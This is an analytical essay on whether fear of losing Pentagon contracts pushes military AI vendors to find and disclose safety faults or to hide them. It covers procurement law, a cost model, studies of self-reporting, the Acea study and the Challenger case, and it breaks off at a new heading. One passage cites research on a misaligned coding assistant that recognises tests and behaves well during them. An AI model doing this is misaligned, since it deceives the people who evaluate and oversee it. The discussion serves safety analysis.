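# Contract loss as a safety discipline on military AI vendors

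## How the Pentagon buys AI and what a vendor can lose

The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025) buys artificial intelligence from private companies. Since 2025 its suppliers have included frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Some of the work supports lethal operations. According to press reports cited in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, by the procurement law scholar Jessica Tillipman (2026), Anthropic's model, Claude, was generating proposed targets for the American campaign in Iran in early 2026.

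A model in that position can have safety faults. It may output a false coordinate, act beyond its instructions, or fall short in subtler ways on alignment, the degree to which an AI system reliably does what its developers and users intend. The vendor may know of such a fault before the military does. Contract loss means any loss of business that the government imposes on a vendor, from non-renewal of a contract to exclusion from all federal work. The prospect of it might push a vendor to look for faults, but it might also push the vendor to hide what it finds. Which happens depends a good deal on how the purchasing system works.

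### Three ways to buy a model

The Pentagon's traditional way to buy is a contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for purchasing. A contracting officer, who has authority to bind the government, signs for the Pentagon. The FAR provides default clauses and dispute procedures, so both sides know roughly what terms to expect before they negotiate. Unlike an ordinary customer, the government can order changes to the work and end the contract when that suits it. The vendor can bring claims under the Contract Disputes Act, but Tillipman notes that relief comes late, usually as money, and that the vendor typically has to keep performing in the meantime.

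The contracting officer's choice of disputes clause determines how far that duty to keep performing extends, according to an article in the magazine Defense Acquisition (2025). Under the basic clause, the vendor must keep performing during disputes that arise under the contract's own terms. An alternate version adds disputes that are only related to the contract, including those for which no clause offers a remedy. So a lab that believed the military was using its model outside the agreed limits could have to keep supplying the model while its claim was pending.

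Press reports suggest that many recent AI deals instead use an other transaction agreement, which is a contract in the everyday sense but not a standard contract, grant or cooperative agreement. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, the Pentagon may use one for a prototype, defined broadly enough to include a pilot or a novel application of commercial technology. The project must usually involve a "nontraditional" defense contractor, a category meant for firms outside the established arms industry, or meet one of several other conditions, such as private money covering a third of the cost. An agreement that officials expect to cost between $100 million and $500 million needs a written finding from the head of the contracting activity. Above $500 million, a more senior official must approve it and Congress gets 30 days' notice.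 Anthropic's July 2025 deal was an other transaction agreement for a two-year prototype, with a $200 million ceiling. Bell (2024), in *U.S. Department of Defense Issues Updated "Other Transactions Guide"*, put defense spending through such agreements at more than $37 billion from 2019 through 2021.

Most procurement rules do not apply to other transaction agreements. Training slides for corporate lawyers from ACC (2025), the Association of Corporate Counsel, list the FAR, its defense supplement and the Contract Disputes Act among the laws that do not apply. A vendor has only the rights to terminate, object or seek a ruling that it negotiated, and the Pentagon can end an agreement at will only if the agreement gives it that power. However, agreements that pay more than $5 million must generally let the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, examine the participants' records.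 Firms with no recent history of government audits are exempt, and officials can waive the requirement.

A lab can also supply the military without having a contract with it. A prime contractor, the company that holds the government contract, builds the lab's model into its own product. For example, Claude runs on classified networks inside Palantir's Maven Smart System. If the model causes a problem, the Pentagon's contract is with Palantir, so it would first complain to Palantir. The lab's own rights may depend on a separate commercial agreement with Palantir that gives the lab different remedies and leverage.

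Outsiders often cannot tell which route a deal has taken. When OpenAI announced an arrangement with the Pentagon at the end of February 2026, it called it an "agreement," a "contract" and a "deal" without identifying the instrument. Tillipman doubts that the wording matters much. She thinks what a vendor can enforce in practice depends on the technical controls it keeps once its model is running inside a government system or another company's platform.

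### The forms of contract loss

The mildest consequence is a bad performance rating. On contracts under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), officials evaluate vendors in a shared database, the Contractor Performance Assessment Reporting System. Under the regulation's *42.1503 Procedures*, the contracting officer is responsible for the evaluation unless the agency has assigned it to someone else. Technical staff, program managers and sometimes the product's users contribute. They rate quality, cost control, schedule, business relations and other matters, such as a failure to report as the contract requires, on a five-step scale from "exceptional" to "unsatisfactory." The lower ratings depend largely on how well the vendor fixes problems. A vendor that had a major problem but recovered without any effect on the contract can still earn "satisfactory." A serious problem with no fix yet,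 or only a weak one, means "marginal," and a serious problem that the vendor tried but failed to fix means "unsatisfactory."

The vendor has 14 days to comment on its grade, and someone above the contracting officer reviews any disagreement, but the agency makes the final decision. Officials choosing among bidders use the grade for three years after the work ends, but the public does not see it. Agencies keep grades on classified contracts out of the shared database and handle them under their own procedures. The FAR's grading rules do not automatically cover other transaction agreements, because the FAR does not govern those agreements. In 2025 the House and Senate both considered replacing these evaluations, for Pentagon vendors, with a record of negative events only (Edwards, 2025, *Congress Eyes 'Negative-Only' Evaluation System for DOD Contractor Performance*). The final defense act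 for 2026 left the plan out, according to the law firm PilieroMazza.

Non-renewal costs the vendor future income and requires no fault on its part. If a FAR contract has option years, the government can exercise them or let them lapse without giving the vendor a hearing. For a prototype under an other transaction agreement, the closest thing to renewal is a follow-on production award. The Pentagon may, but need not, give this award to the same vendor without a new competition if it first chose the vendor competitively and judges that the prototype succeeded. For a follow-on above $100 million, a senior official must also find in writing that using this authority is essential to critical national security objectives. A vendor that misses out loses that work but can still bid on everything else.

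Termination for convenience ends a contract early without assigning fault. The contracting officer can use it at any time on any FAR contract, according to *Tools of the Trade*, a guide for contractors by the law firm King & Spalding. The vendor gets no hearing beforehand. It negotiates a settlement that compensates it, but not for the profit it expected on the work left undone. The termination applies only to that contract, or to part of it. A draft government rule would give vendors 90 days instead of a year to submit their settlement proposals, according to the law firm Wiley's *FAR Council Begins Rulemaking to Implement FAR Overhaul* (2026).

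An agency can also terminate a contract for default under Part 49 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, but the contracting officer must then cite a failure by the vendor to perform as promised. The officer often first sends a written warning that gives the vendor a chance to fix the failure. The vendor can contest the termination afterward under the Contract Disputes Act, and if it wins, the termination normally becomes one for convenience. A default ends only that contract, but the agency must record it within three days in a database that the public can generally read, and officials elsewhere must use that record when they choose vendors.

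Suspension and debarment go much further. A suspended company cannot win new federal contracts while an investigation or legal case runs, and a debarred company cannot win any for a fixed term, generally three years at most. Under *Subpart 9.4* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a suspending and debarring official makes the decision. The official can debar a company over a conviction or civil judgment for fraud, bribery, false statements or similar offenses. Without a court's finding, the official needs a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that another listed cause applies. These causes include a willful failure to perform, a history of poor performance, and a knowing failure by the company's leaders to disclose credible evidence of certain federal crimes, false claims or significant overpayments. A catch-all covers anything else serious enough to affect the company's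 "present responsibility." Selling an unsafe product is not specifically listed, so a case that began with a safety fault would probably have to rely on poor performance or the catch-all, unless the company had also lied about the fault.

A company facing debarment gets written reasons and 30 days to respond. If the key facts are genuinely disputed and no conviction or judgment has settled them, the company can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and confront the agency's witnesses. But it is excluded as soon as the official proposes debarment. Suspension requires only "adequate evidence," such as an indictment, and the company responds after the suspension has begun. If no legal proceedings follow, the suspension must end after 12 months, or 18 if prosecutors ask for more time.

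Suspension and debarment both bind the whole executive branch and, by default, cover every division of the company. Other contractors may not give the company subcontracts above $45,000 without a compelling reason. Commercially available off-the-shelf items are exempt from the subcontract ban, which might matter for a lab whose model anyone can buy. Agencies can let existing contracts continue, though without new work or extensions, and an agency head can authorize an exception for compelling reasons. The debarring official may decide not to debar, and should consider whether the company reported the misconduct promptly, cooperated with investigators and improved its controls. In principle, both measures are meant to protect the government and are "not for purposes of punishment."

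A supply chain risk designation rests on national security grounds and does not require proof of misconduct. Under the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, the Secretary of Defense, or the secretary of the Army, Navy or Air Force, can exclude a supplier from purchases for national security systems, broadly those that serve military, intelligence or classified purposes. The secretary must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that the exclusion is necessary and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and notify committees of Congress. The law defines supply chain risk narrowly, as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function ..." a system.

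The statute gives the supplier no hearing. If the secretary also withholds the reasons on security grounds, the supplier cannot challenge the action in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any federal court. Congress simplified the procedure in December 2024 by no longer requiring two senior Pentagon officials to make a joint recommendation based on an intelligence risk assessment.

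On paper, such a designation covers less than a debarment because it applies only to national security systems. But it can cover models supplied through another company's platform, since the secretary can direct a prime contractor to exclude the supplier. It has no fixed end date, and it marks the company as a security threat, which is a good reason to rank it as the harshest of these measures. A separate statute, the U.S. Code's *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, gives the head of any federal agency a similar power after a joint recommendation from the agency's acquisition and information chiefs. Except in urgent cases, that statute entitles the company to notice and 30 days to object. The Pentagon invoked both statutes against Anthropic in March 2026. In the litigation that followed, government lawyers accepted that the designation under the defense statute did not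 stop Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their other work, as Wiley recounts in *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*.

Some of these details are changing because the government is rewriting the entire FAR. The Pentagon planned to apply its first batch of interim texts from February 1, 2026, according to the Department of War's *DoW Rollout of RFO Class Deviations* (2025). Agencies across the government have already signed contracts on rewritten terms, according to Wiley's *FAR and DFARS Overhaul*. By late September 2026, officials had issued eight of twelve proposed permanent rules, including one on debarment, but had given no date for final versions, Wiley reported in *FAR Council Issues Second Round of FAR Overhaul Proposed Rules*.

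Fines and lawsuits are a different kind of threat from exclusion. Under the False Claims Act, the government, or a whistleblower suing on its behalf, can recover up to three times its losses from a company that knowingly billed it on false pretenses. The damages can hurt the company badly, but it may still be able to sell to the government. A civil judgment for fraud is a ground for debarment, and an official deciding whether to debar a company should consider whether it has paid what it owes, though either penalty can be imposed without the other.

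### What a vendor can do about a fault

Suppose a lab supplies a model that reports where vehicles are in drone video. When the feed drops out, the model sometimes keeps reporting made-up positions.

Diligence is effort spent looking for and fixing safety faults. The lab deliberately cuts the feed in thousands of test runs, finds that the model invents positions, and retrains it until it stops doing so.

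Disclosure means telling the buyer about a fault or incident the buyer has not found. For example, engineers spot the invented positions in the lab's logs, and the lab writes to the Pentagon's program office that week, before any soldier has noticed.

Concealment is keeping a known fault or incident from the buyer, including by reporting it late or only in part. For example, the lab is concealing a fault if it knows about the invented positions but mentions only "intermittent delays in the video feed" in its monthly report.

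Deliberate ignorance means avoiding the search for faults because knowing about them would hurt the vendor. For example, an engineer might propose testing the system with the feed cut, and a manager might refuse because the vendor would have to report a bad result to the Pentagon.

A lab that diligently looks for flaws might still repair the model without disclosing what it found, which would leave the military trusting months of old reports with invented positions in them. Outsiders would also find it hard to prove that a lab stayed ignorant on purpose, since a test that a manager blocked out of fear looks the same as one that nobody had the budget to run.

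### The argument for contract loss as a discipline

The claim that fear of contract loss makes vendors careful rests on four premises:

1. The buyer can bring itself to drop the vendor, and the vendor would feel the loss.
2. Faults come to light even if the vendor is silent.
3. Disclosing a fault costs the vendor less than having someone else expose it.
4. What the buyer punishes is unsafe performance.

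If all four conditions hold, fear of loss makes a vendor diligent. The lab with the drone model expects that the model's fault will be discovered, that it will be penalized, and that the penalty will be smaller if it reports the fault first. Its best course is then to find the fault early, fix it, and report whatever it could not fix in time.

The reasoning fails if any one of its premises is false. The threat is empty if the Pentagon relies on the model too heavily to give it up, or if the lab earns too little from the Pentagon to care about losing the contract. If nobody in the military could trace a wrong position back to the model, the lab can safely stay silent. If an honest report brings the same penalty as exposure, the lab gains nothing by speaking up and may do better never to run the test. And if vendors lose contracts mainly for other reasons, such as late delivery or a dispute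 over terms, they will learn to avoid those problems and may look for faults no harder than before.

Under the third premise, a lab could lose some business by reporting a fault and still be right to report it, provided that exposure would cost it more. This comparison has to include the chance that the fault is never exposed, so the third premise is closely tied to the second. The answers may also differ between forms of contract loss, because a contracting officer can give a "marginal" rating far more easily than the Pentagon can exclude a supplier from its classified systems, and the rating will hurt the vendor far less.

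## When fear of loss leads to care and when it leads to hiding

A vendor deciding whether to report a fault compares the sure cost of reporting, which is whatever the buyer does to vendors that report, with the possible cost of being found out. A simple example with invented numbers illustrates this comparison for the lab whose drone model reports made-up vehicle positions. All amounts are in millions of dollars.

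- The contract is worth L = 200 to the lab, which matches the ceiling of Anthropic's 2025 agreement.
- The system has a serious fault with chance q = 0.3.
- Looking for the fault costs c = 3, and the search always finds a fault that exists.
- Repairing it costs F = 5.
- If nobody repairs the fault, the buyer discovers it with chance p = 0.2 and cancels the contract.
- A lab that knew about the fault and hid it then pays an extra S = 100, for instance in fines or lost work elsewhere.
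- A lab that discloses the fault loses a share d of the contract.

Assume for now that the lab cares only about money and is neutral about risk, so it treats a one-in-five chance of losing 200 as a loss of 40. It does whatever costs least on average.

### Faults the lab can repair quietly

Suppose the lab can retrain the model and ship the new version in a routine update, without explaining why. Looking for a fault costs 3, plus a 30% chance of a repair bill of 5, for an average cost of c + qF = 4.5. If the lab doesn't look, a fault that exists has a 20% chance of being found by the buyer, which would lose the lab a contract worth 200. The average cost of not looking is therefore qpL = 0.3 × 0.2 × 200 = 12, so the lab looks. If the contract were worth only 50, that cost would fall to 3 and the lab wouldn't look. Looking is the less expensive choice only when the contract is worth more than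 75.

Here a bigger threat of losing the contract makes the lab more careful but doesn't make it disclose faults. Once the lab has fixed the model, telling the Pentagon about the old fault could only cost it money, so it keeps quiet.

This is close to the theory of deterrence in the economist Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). In his account, people commit an offense when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time, so either a higher chance of conviction or a harsher punishment will discourage them. For someone neutral about risk, only the chance of conviction multiplied by the size of the punishment matters. A government could then save on police by catching few offenders and punishing them severely. In the same way, a Pentagon that found only 10% of faults instead of 20% could keep the lab just as careful by putting twice as much business at stake.

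Becker saw a practical limit to severe punishment, since judges and juries may refuse to convict if the punishment is very high. A contracting officer might hesitate for similar reasons to shut down a system that troops use every day.

### Faults the lab cannot repair alone

Now suppose the model runs on a classified network and the lab can't replace it without telling the Pentagon why. A lab that finds the fault must either hide it or disclose it. Hiding it costs p(L + S) = 0.2 × 300 = 60 on average, and disclosing it costs dL + F. If the Pentagon cancels the contract of any vendor that admits to a serious fault, d = 1 and disclosure costs 205, so the lab hides the fault.

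The lab can also anticipate this. Searching costs 3 and carries a 30% chance of leaving the lab with a secret that costs 60, for an expected total of 21. Not searching still costs 12. The table shows how the result changes with the buyer's behavior.

| What the buyer does | Hiding a known fault | Disclosing it | Looking | Not looking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancels the whole contract on disclosure (d = 1) | 60 | 205 | 21 | 12 | Lab doesn't look, and hides any fault it stumbles on |
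| The same, with L and S both doubled | 120 | 405 | 39 | 24 | No change |
| Takes away a fifth of the contract (d = 0.2) | 60 | 45 | 16.5 | 12 | Lab would disclose a fault, but doesn't look |
| Takes away a tenth (d = 0.1) | 60 | 25 | 10.5 | 12 | Lab looks and discloses |
| Takes away a fifth, but finds 80% of faults itself (p = 0.8) | 240 | 45 | 16.5 | 48 | Lab looks and discloses |

The lab that stands to lose a fifth of its contract is the unusual case. It is honest by most ordinary tests, and would report invented positions if an engineer happened to notice them in the logs. But it is also deliberately ignorant. It would never pay for the test that cuts the video feed, because it is better off not knowing the result.

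Some algebra gives the exact limits. The lab discloses a fault it already knows about as long as d is below 0.275. It goes looking only if c + q(dL + F) is less than qpL, which rearranges to

d < p − (c/q + F)/L = 0.2 − 15/200 = 0.125.

For a lab to look for faults, the share of the contract it loses by reporting one (d) must be smaller than the chance that the buyer would have found the fault anyway, by enough to cover the cost of searching and repairing. A larger contract shrinks the margin needed, but d must still be below that chance. A contract above 300 is enough when d is 0.15, but no contract is large enough when d is 0.2.

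When disclosing a fault costs the whole contract, a lab never gains by searching for faults, whatever the other numbers are. A lab that finds a fault expects to lose p(L + S) if it hides it or L + F if it discloses it. Both are more than pL, the expected loss from a fault it doesn't know about, so finding the fault makes the lab worse off even if the search is free.

Raising the penalty for hiding, S, never makes searching more attractive either. A lab that hasn't searched can't be guilty of hiding anything, so the penalty affects only labs that have. With d = 0.2 and no penalty, a lab that knew of the fault would hide it, at a cost of 40, and searching would cost 15. With a penalty of 100, the same lab would disclose the fault, but searching would cost 16.5, so the lab would have slightly less reason to search.

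Becker's idea that harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of it also fails here, even for a risk-neutral vendor. A lab that doesn't look for faults expects to lose 12 whether it has a contract worth 200 with a 20% chance of discovery or one worth 50 with an 80% chance. But if disclosing a fault loses the lab a fifth of the contract (d = 0.2), looking has an expected cost of 16.5 with the large contract and 7.5 with the small one, so only the lab with the small contract looks. Looking costs more with the large contract because a lab that discloses is certain to lose that fifth, which is 40 rather than 10. A buyer that is bad at finding faults therefore can't make up for it by threatening a bigger loss, at least for faults of this kind.

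The choice is simpler once an incident has happened. Say the drone model has sent a patrol to an empty field, and the lab's engineers have seen in the logs that the vehicles never existed. The lab can no longer avoid knowing by not searching. It can only hide the incident or disclose it, so a penalty for hiding, S, does help. If disclosure costs half the contract, the lab hides the incident when S is 100 and reports it once S passes 325. If disclosure costs the whole contract, S has to exceed 825, more than four times the contract's value. Exclusion from all federal work might hurt some vendors that much, but an official would have to be willing to impose it.

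### Self-reporting and self-auditing

The legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, extended Becker's model to let offenders turn themselves in. An offender who reports is sure to receive a sanction, while one who stays silent may be investigated and receives a larger sanction if caught. People report if the sanction for reporting is no higher than the larger one multiplied by the chance of being caught. By setting the sanction for reporting at that level or just below, the authorities can get offenders to report without making the offense any more attractive, and can spend less on investigations.

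The discount for self-reporting has to be large when detection is unlikely. If the chance of discovery is 20%, an offender who reports should pay no more than a fifth of what one who stays silent would pay if caught. Kaplow and Shavell thought real discounts were often much too small, and noted that the same reasoning applies to private contracts, such as an employer's policy toward workers who admit to petty theft.

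In their main model, though, offenders know what they have done. The paper mentions only in passing that some don't, such as a company unaware that the law treats one of its chemicals as toxic. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) models that problem with a firm that must pay for an investigation before it can learn what harm it is causing or how to fix it.

Their motivating example was the Coors Brewing Company, which carried out a costly environmental review of its brewery in Golden, Colorado, and found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. When Coors disclosed the violations, Colorado's health department used the disclosure to seek more than $1 million in fines. The department would never have known about the violations without the review.

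Pfaff and Sanchirico showed that ordinary fines lead firms to investigate too little. An investigation creates documents and witnesses, which make the regulator more likely to catch whatever the firm doesn't fix. Suppose, using figures from one of their examples, that the regulator catches 30% of harms at firms that have investigated and 15% at firms that haven't. A fine of about 3.3 times the harm gives firms that have investigated the right incentive to fix problems, because on average they expect to pay the full cost of what they leave unfixed. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only half of that cost.

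The vendor model above leaves out this effect, which would raise the cost of looking. When disclosure costs the whole contract, looking would cost 30 instead of 21 if a lab's own test reports raised the chance of exposure from 20% to 30%.

Their basic remedy is to fine firms more if they didn't investigate. Since regulators usually can't observe how hard a firm looked, Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three indirect signs of it. The first is how the regulator found the harm. If incriminating documents turn up mostly at firms that investigate, the regulator can impose a lower fine when it finds such documents and a higher one when it finds the harm without them. The second is disclosure, though they warned that a firm might report small violations to distract from serious ones. They called the third "inverse negligence," an extra fine for harms that the firm would have fixed if it had known about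 them. Criminal law, by contrast, usually punishes a firm more for having known.

Inverse negligence would make the drone lab search for faults. If disclosure costs the lab a fifth of the contract, an extra penalty of just over 75 for missing a fault that a search would have revealed is enough. It is hard to decide which tests a careful vendor would have run. Product liability law already does some of this, according to *Operational Agency* (2026), an article on culpability for AI systems. Courts can treat a seller as having known what reasonable testing would have revealed. But they can also admit a company's internal safety reports as proof that it knew of a danger, which gives the company a reason not to write them.

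An outside auditor could help by reporting whether the vendor looked for problems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that auditors assess labs against relevant standards, including informal best practice, as well as against the labs' own claims. A lab judged only on its own claims could pass by claiming very little.

A vendor that faces no penalty for the faults it reports also has less reason to prevent them. The vendor model leaves out this effect because it treats the chance of a fault as fixed. American states tried similar leniency with polluters, and Guerrero and Innes found that limited immunity tended to reduce toxic pollution while sweeping immunity increased it.

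### An Italian utility that scored its contractors

The best field evidence that the threat of losing future business can make contractors more careful comes from Acea, a utility that supplies electricity and water in and around Rome. *Past Performance and Procurement Outcomes* (Andreyanov, Decarolis and colleagues, 2023) studies what happened when Acea began grading the contractors that maintain its power grid.

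Several fatal accidents had led Acea to tighten its inspections. From October 2007 its engineers marked work sites against a fixed list of 136 safety and quality items, about 34 of which they could check on a typical visit. Each week Acea picked active sites to inspect at random, and it also picked the three-person inspection teams at random. It didn't tell contractors what the scores were for until December 2007, when it announced that future auctions would award 75% of the points for price and 25% for a reputation index, a weighted average of the contractor's inspection results over the previous 12 months.

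Contractors had been complying with about 25% of the items inspectors checked. Compliance was above 80% by the time Acea held its first auction under the new rule, in 2010, and then settled at about 90% through 2017, when the data end. Compliance on work site safety rose from 31% before the announcement to 75% after it and 92% during the scoring auctions. Essentially all the active contractors improved, so the change didn't come mainly from bad firms leaving.

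Andreyanov and colleagues had good reasons to think that the prospect of losing work caused much of this. Before the announcement, contractors were most likely to fail the items that would later carry the most weight in the index, but afterward they were most likely to pass them. Blackouts also became rarer and shorter than at comparable utilities, which suggests that contractors weren't just improving what was on the checklist. Acea left its water business out of the reform, and leakage there didn't improve. The researchers estimated that Acea paid essentially no more for the higher quality.

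Their estimate of the safety benefit, €3.5 million to €5.3 million a year, is less reliable because they converted lapses on site into deaths using an engineers' rule of thumb of one fatal accident for every 200,000 to 300,000 small lapses. The blackout figures are better evidence of a real improvement.

It's also unclear how much the threat of losing contracts explains compliance in the later years. Acea dropped the scoring auctions in 2011, after about a year, because contractors complained and its own lawyers disagreed about whether the rule was legal. It went back to choosing contractors on price, but let inspectors suspend work if they found major problems. Compliance stayed high, perhaps because contractors kept the equipment they had bought and the habits they had formed, or because they worried about suspension.

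For military AI, the study supports the part of the model where vendors can repair faults quietly. A contractor could buy helmets or put up warning signs without asking Acea, and random inspections gave it a good chance of being caught if it didn't. The penalty was modest and gradual, a few points in the next auction. Acea's contracts had always contained formal penalties, but it never enforced them because the Italian courts were too slow. Contractors didn't have to report their own faults, so the study can't show whether they would have disclosed one that the inspectors had missed. Acea's inspectors also had a list of 136 items to check, and no similar list covers most of what can go wrong with a frontier model.

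### What the model leaves out

The model's biggest omission is probably the vendor's other customers. Suppose exposure of the fault would also cost the lab 300 in commercial business, while a confidential report to the Pentagon would cost it none. Not looking would then cost 30 instead of 12. At d = 0.2, looking still costs 16.5, so the lab looks and discloses. With more than 875 of other business at stake, it would look and disclose even if the Pentagon cancelled the whole contract. A frontier lab could well have that much to lose, so the model's more pessimistic results are less certain for the largest companies than for a start-up that sells mainly to the military.

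This depends on the report staying confidential. If it leaks, the lab may lose the commercial business anyway. Companies seem cautious about publishing this kind of information. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that AI companies disclose less about risks than about capabilities, and that only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work. Rivals may also learn from a report. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) modeled a lab whose warning about a dangerous capability also reveals its research progress, and found that such a warning can prompt a competitor to speed up. A report that a drone model invents positions would reveal much less about a lab's progress.

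Whether a lab hides faults also depends on the people who work there. Some engineers would run a safety test even if it put the contract at risk, because soldiers could die, and some would leak a fault that their managers had buried. The prospect of a leak makes hiding riskier, which pushes a lab to disclose what it knows, but it also gives a cynical manager another reason to make sure that nobody at the lab finds the fault in the first place.

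Repeated dealings could encourage vendors either to report faults or to hide them. A vendor that expects to sell to the Pentagon for decades might accept a loss today to earn trust, and a program office that treats one honest vendor well gives others a reason to come forward. But if the office drops the first vendor that reports a serious fault, the others will probably assume that d is close to 1, whatever the contract's terms.

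Attitudes to risk also affect disclosure. A company that couldn't survive losing the contract might pay more than its expected loss to remove that risk, and so disclose a little more readily than expected losses alone would suggest. Managers who expect to leave before anyone finds the fault would be more inclined to hide it.

### Which case alignment faults resemble

Some faults in AI systems are easy to repair quietly. If a lab runs the drone model on its own servers, the lab can retrain the model to stop inventing positions and swap in the new version overnight. It probably can't do this if the model runs on a classified network inside another company's product, because someone else has to install the update and may ask what it is for.

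Alignment faults are likely to be harder to fix. A lab that finds its model acting against instructions in rare situations might not know how to train the behavior out, or how to check whether it had succeeded. The safest remedy might be to restrict how soldiers use the model, and the lab can't do that without telling the Pentagon.

The search may also fail. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) describes a company that runs a coding assistant through 1,000 tests before using it 10,000 times. The company starts with even odds that the assistant is misaligned, which here means that it would rather write insecure code once it is in use. The company deploys the assistant only if it detects no insecure code in the tests. If a misaligned assistant wrote insecure code 1% of the time, both in tests and in use, and the tests always caught it, the assistant would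 have about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing. If it can recognize the tests and behaves well during them, it always passes, and the odds that it is misaligned are still even.

A lab gains less from looking for faults when its tests are weak. In the quiet-repair case, with a contract worth 200, the lab looks only if its search would catch an existing fault at least 29% of the time. If it has to disclose the fault and loses a tenth of the contract, that threshold rises to two times in three. The buyer's chance of finding the fault could easily be lower than 20% too, since a rare misaligned action may look like an ordinary mistake. If the search catches half of faults and the buyer finds one in ten, a lab with only the contract at stake wouldn't look even if disclosure cost it nothing, so the Pentagon would have to pay for the search or do it itself.

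## What contractors did when they knew of a defect

The model implies that a contractor will quietly repair a fault if it can, and will hide one, or avoid finding it, if admitting it would cost too much. Four American cases from the past 40 years show how real contractors behaved. None involves AI, and in one the buyer was NASA, a civilian agency that follows many of the same purchasing rules as the Pentagon. In each case, enough became public to compare what people at the company knew with what the company told its customer.

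### Morton Thiokol and the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its solid rocket motors. Morton Thiokol, which made the motors, had seen signs of trouble in the joint for years. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in June 1986 that Thiokol had found in a 1977 test that the joint opened slightly under pressure when it should have closed. Thiokol told NASA the result but didn't think it would cause significant problems, and scheduled no further tests. Engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the contract, called the design unacceptable. From 1981, inspections after some flights revealed burns on the O-rings, the rubber rings that sealed the joints. Thiokol and NASA responded by raising the amount of damage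 they considered acceptable.

The day before the launch, the forecast was for about 26°F at liftoff. The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F, and on that flight hot gas had blown past the main seals and left the grease "jet black," as the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly described it. He and his colleagues feared that a colder joint would seal too slowly, but had no data to show how much worse it would be. A flight at 75°F had also left some soot, which let the other side argue that temperature wasn't the cause.

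That week, Thiokol was negotiating with NASA over an order for another 120 to 180 motors. It had been the only supplier of the motors since 1973, and analysts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *NASA, Thiokol in Contract Talks at Time of Blast* estimated that NASA brought it $300 million to $400 million a year. On January 21, NASA announced that it intended to bring in a second supplier, according to *NASA's Procurement of Solid Rocket Booster Motors* (1986), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. The threat was mild, since NASA meant to reserve at least half of the following order for Thiokol, and a company spokesman said a competitor would need at least five years to take any business. Still, a NASA official said the plan had helped bring down Thiokol's asking price. Boisjoly later wrote that it was common knowledge inside the company that Thiokol was negotiating a lower price to remain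 the sole supplier.

On the evening of January 27, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, Robert Lund, told NASA managers by phone that the company advised against launching below 53°F. George Hardy of Marshall said he was appalled, but that he wouldn't launch over Thiokol's objection. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, disputed the reasoning and complained, at least to the people in the room with him, that under such a rule NASA might not launch until April. Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes off the line and took about 30. Boisjoly and another engineer kept arguing against the launch. Then, by Boisjoly's account, the senior manager present asked Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat." Four managers made the decision among themselves, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching.

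Thiokol had therefore disclosed its concern and then withdrawn it. Mulloy and his boss knew about the dispute but didn't tell the officials who made the final decision. The flight readiness certificate that a Thiokol vice president signed on January 9 didn't mention the problem either. The Presidential Commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. But the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) found no evidence that hearing about the engineers' concerns would have changed the outcome, and noted that managers at every level had already received information about the joint's flaws.

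Thiokol's own people told investigators about the phone call. Allan McDonald, its senior representative at the launch site, alerted the Commission, according to the Online Ethics Center, a collection of engineering case studies. *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, recounts that company officials described their original advice in a closed session on February 10.

GAO's *Changes to the Solid Rocket Motor Contract* (1988) describes the financial consequences. The contract let NASA cut Thiokol's fee by $10 million after the loss of a shuttle if NASA could show that the joint didn't meet the specifications. NASA expected Thiokol to dispute this. Thiokol could argue that NASA had accepted the design, or that NASA had used economic pressure to get the launch recommendation while the next order was under negotiation. In a 1987 settlement, Thiokol "voluntarily" gave up $10 million, and NASA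 agreed not to formally conclude that the company was responsible.

NASA also covered the cost of the redesign and recovery work, an estimated $505.1 million, but paid no profit on it. At the 6.2% rate that NASA paid on Thiokol's other work for much of that period, the lost profit comes to about $31 million. Thiokol paid another $4.6 million to the families of four crew members, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Challenger Settlements Disclosed*. With the $10 million cut, these losses total about $46 million, or less than two months of Thiokol's revenue from NASA. Because the contract grew, the most that Thiokol could earn in profit on it rose from $84.4 million to $86 million, even after the cut. Thiokol also remained the sole supplier.

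It's hard to say how much the contract talks influenced Thiokol's managers. The Commission concluded that they reversed their position at Marshall's urging "in order to accommodate a major customer," which is close to fear of contract loss but not quite the same. The senior manager testified that NASA's remarks hadn't made much difference to him. Lund said that he had slipped into trying to prove that the motor would fail, when Thiokol normally had to prove that it was ready. The influence of schedule pressure was clearer. NASA was trying to reach 24 flights a year, and the House committee found that NASA's contract incentives emphasized cost and schedule over safety.

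If the contract talks did matter that night, they gave Thiokol a reason to support the launch, because NASA wanted to launch. GAO thought competition would make Thiokol more careful. It warned that a sole supplier may have little incentive to find and correct problems, and Thiokol's record gave this some support. In 1984, NASA inspectors had found 23 breaches of the contract's quality terms at the plant. Thiokol's own auditors had already noticed many of them, but the company had either done nothing or failed to fix them. A rival supplier would have given Thiokol a reason to be safer only if NASA had used the choice between them to reward safety.

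### Northrop's skipped tests

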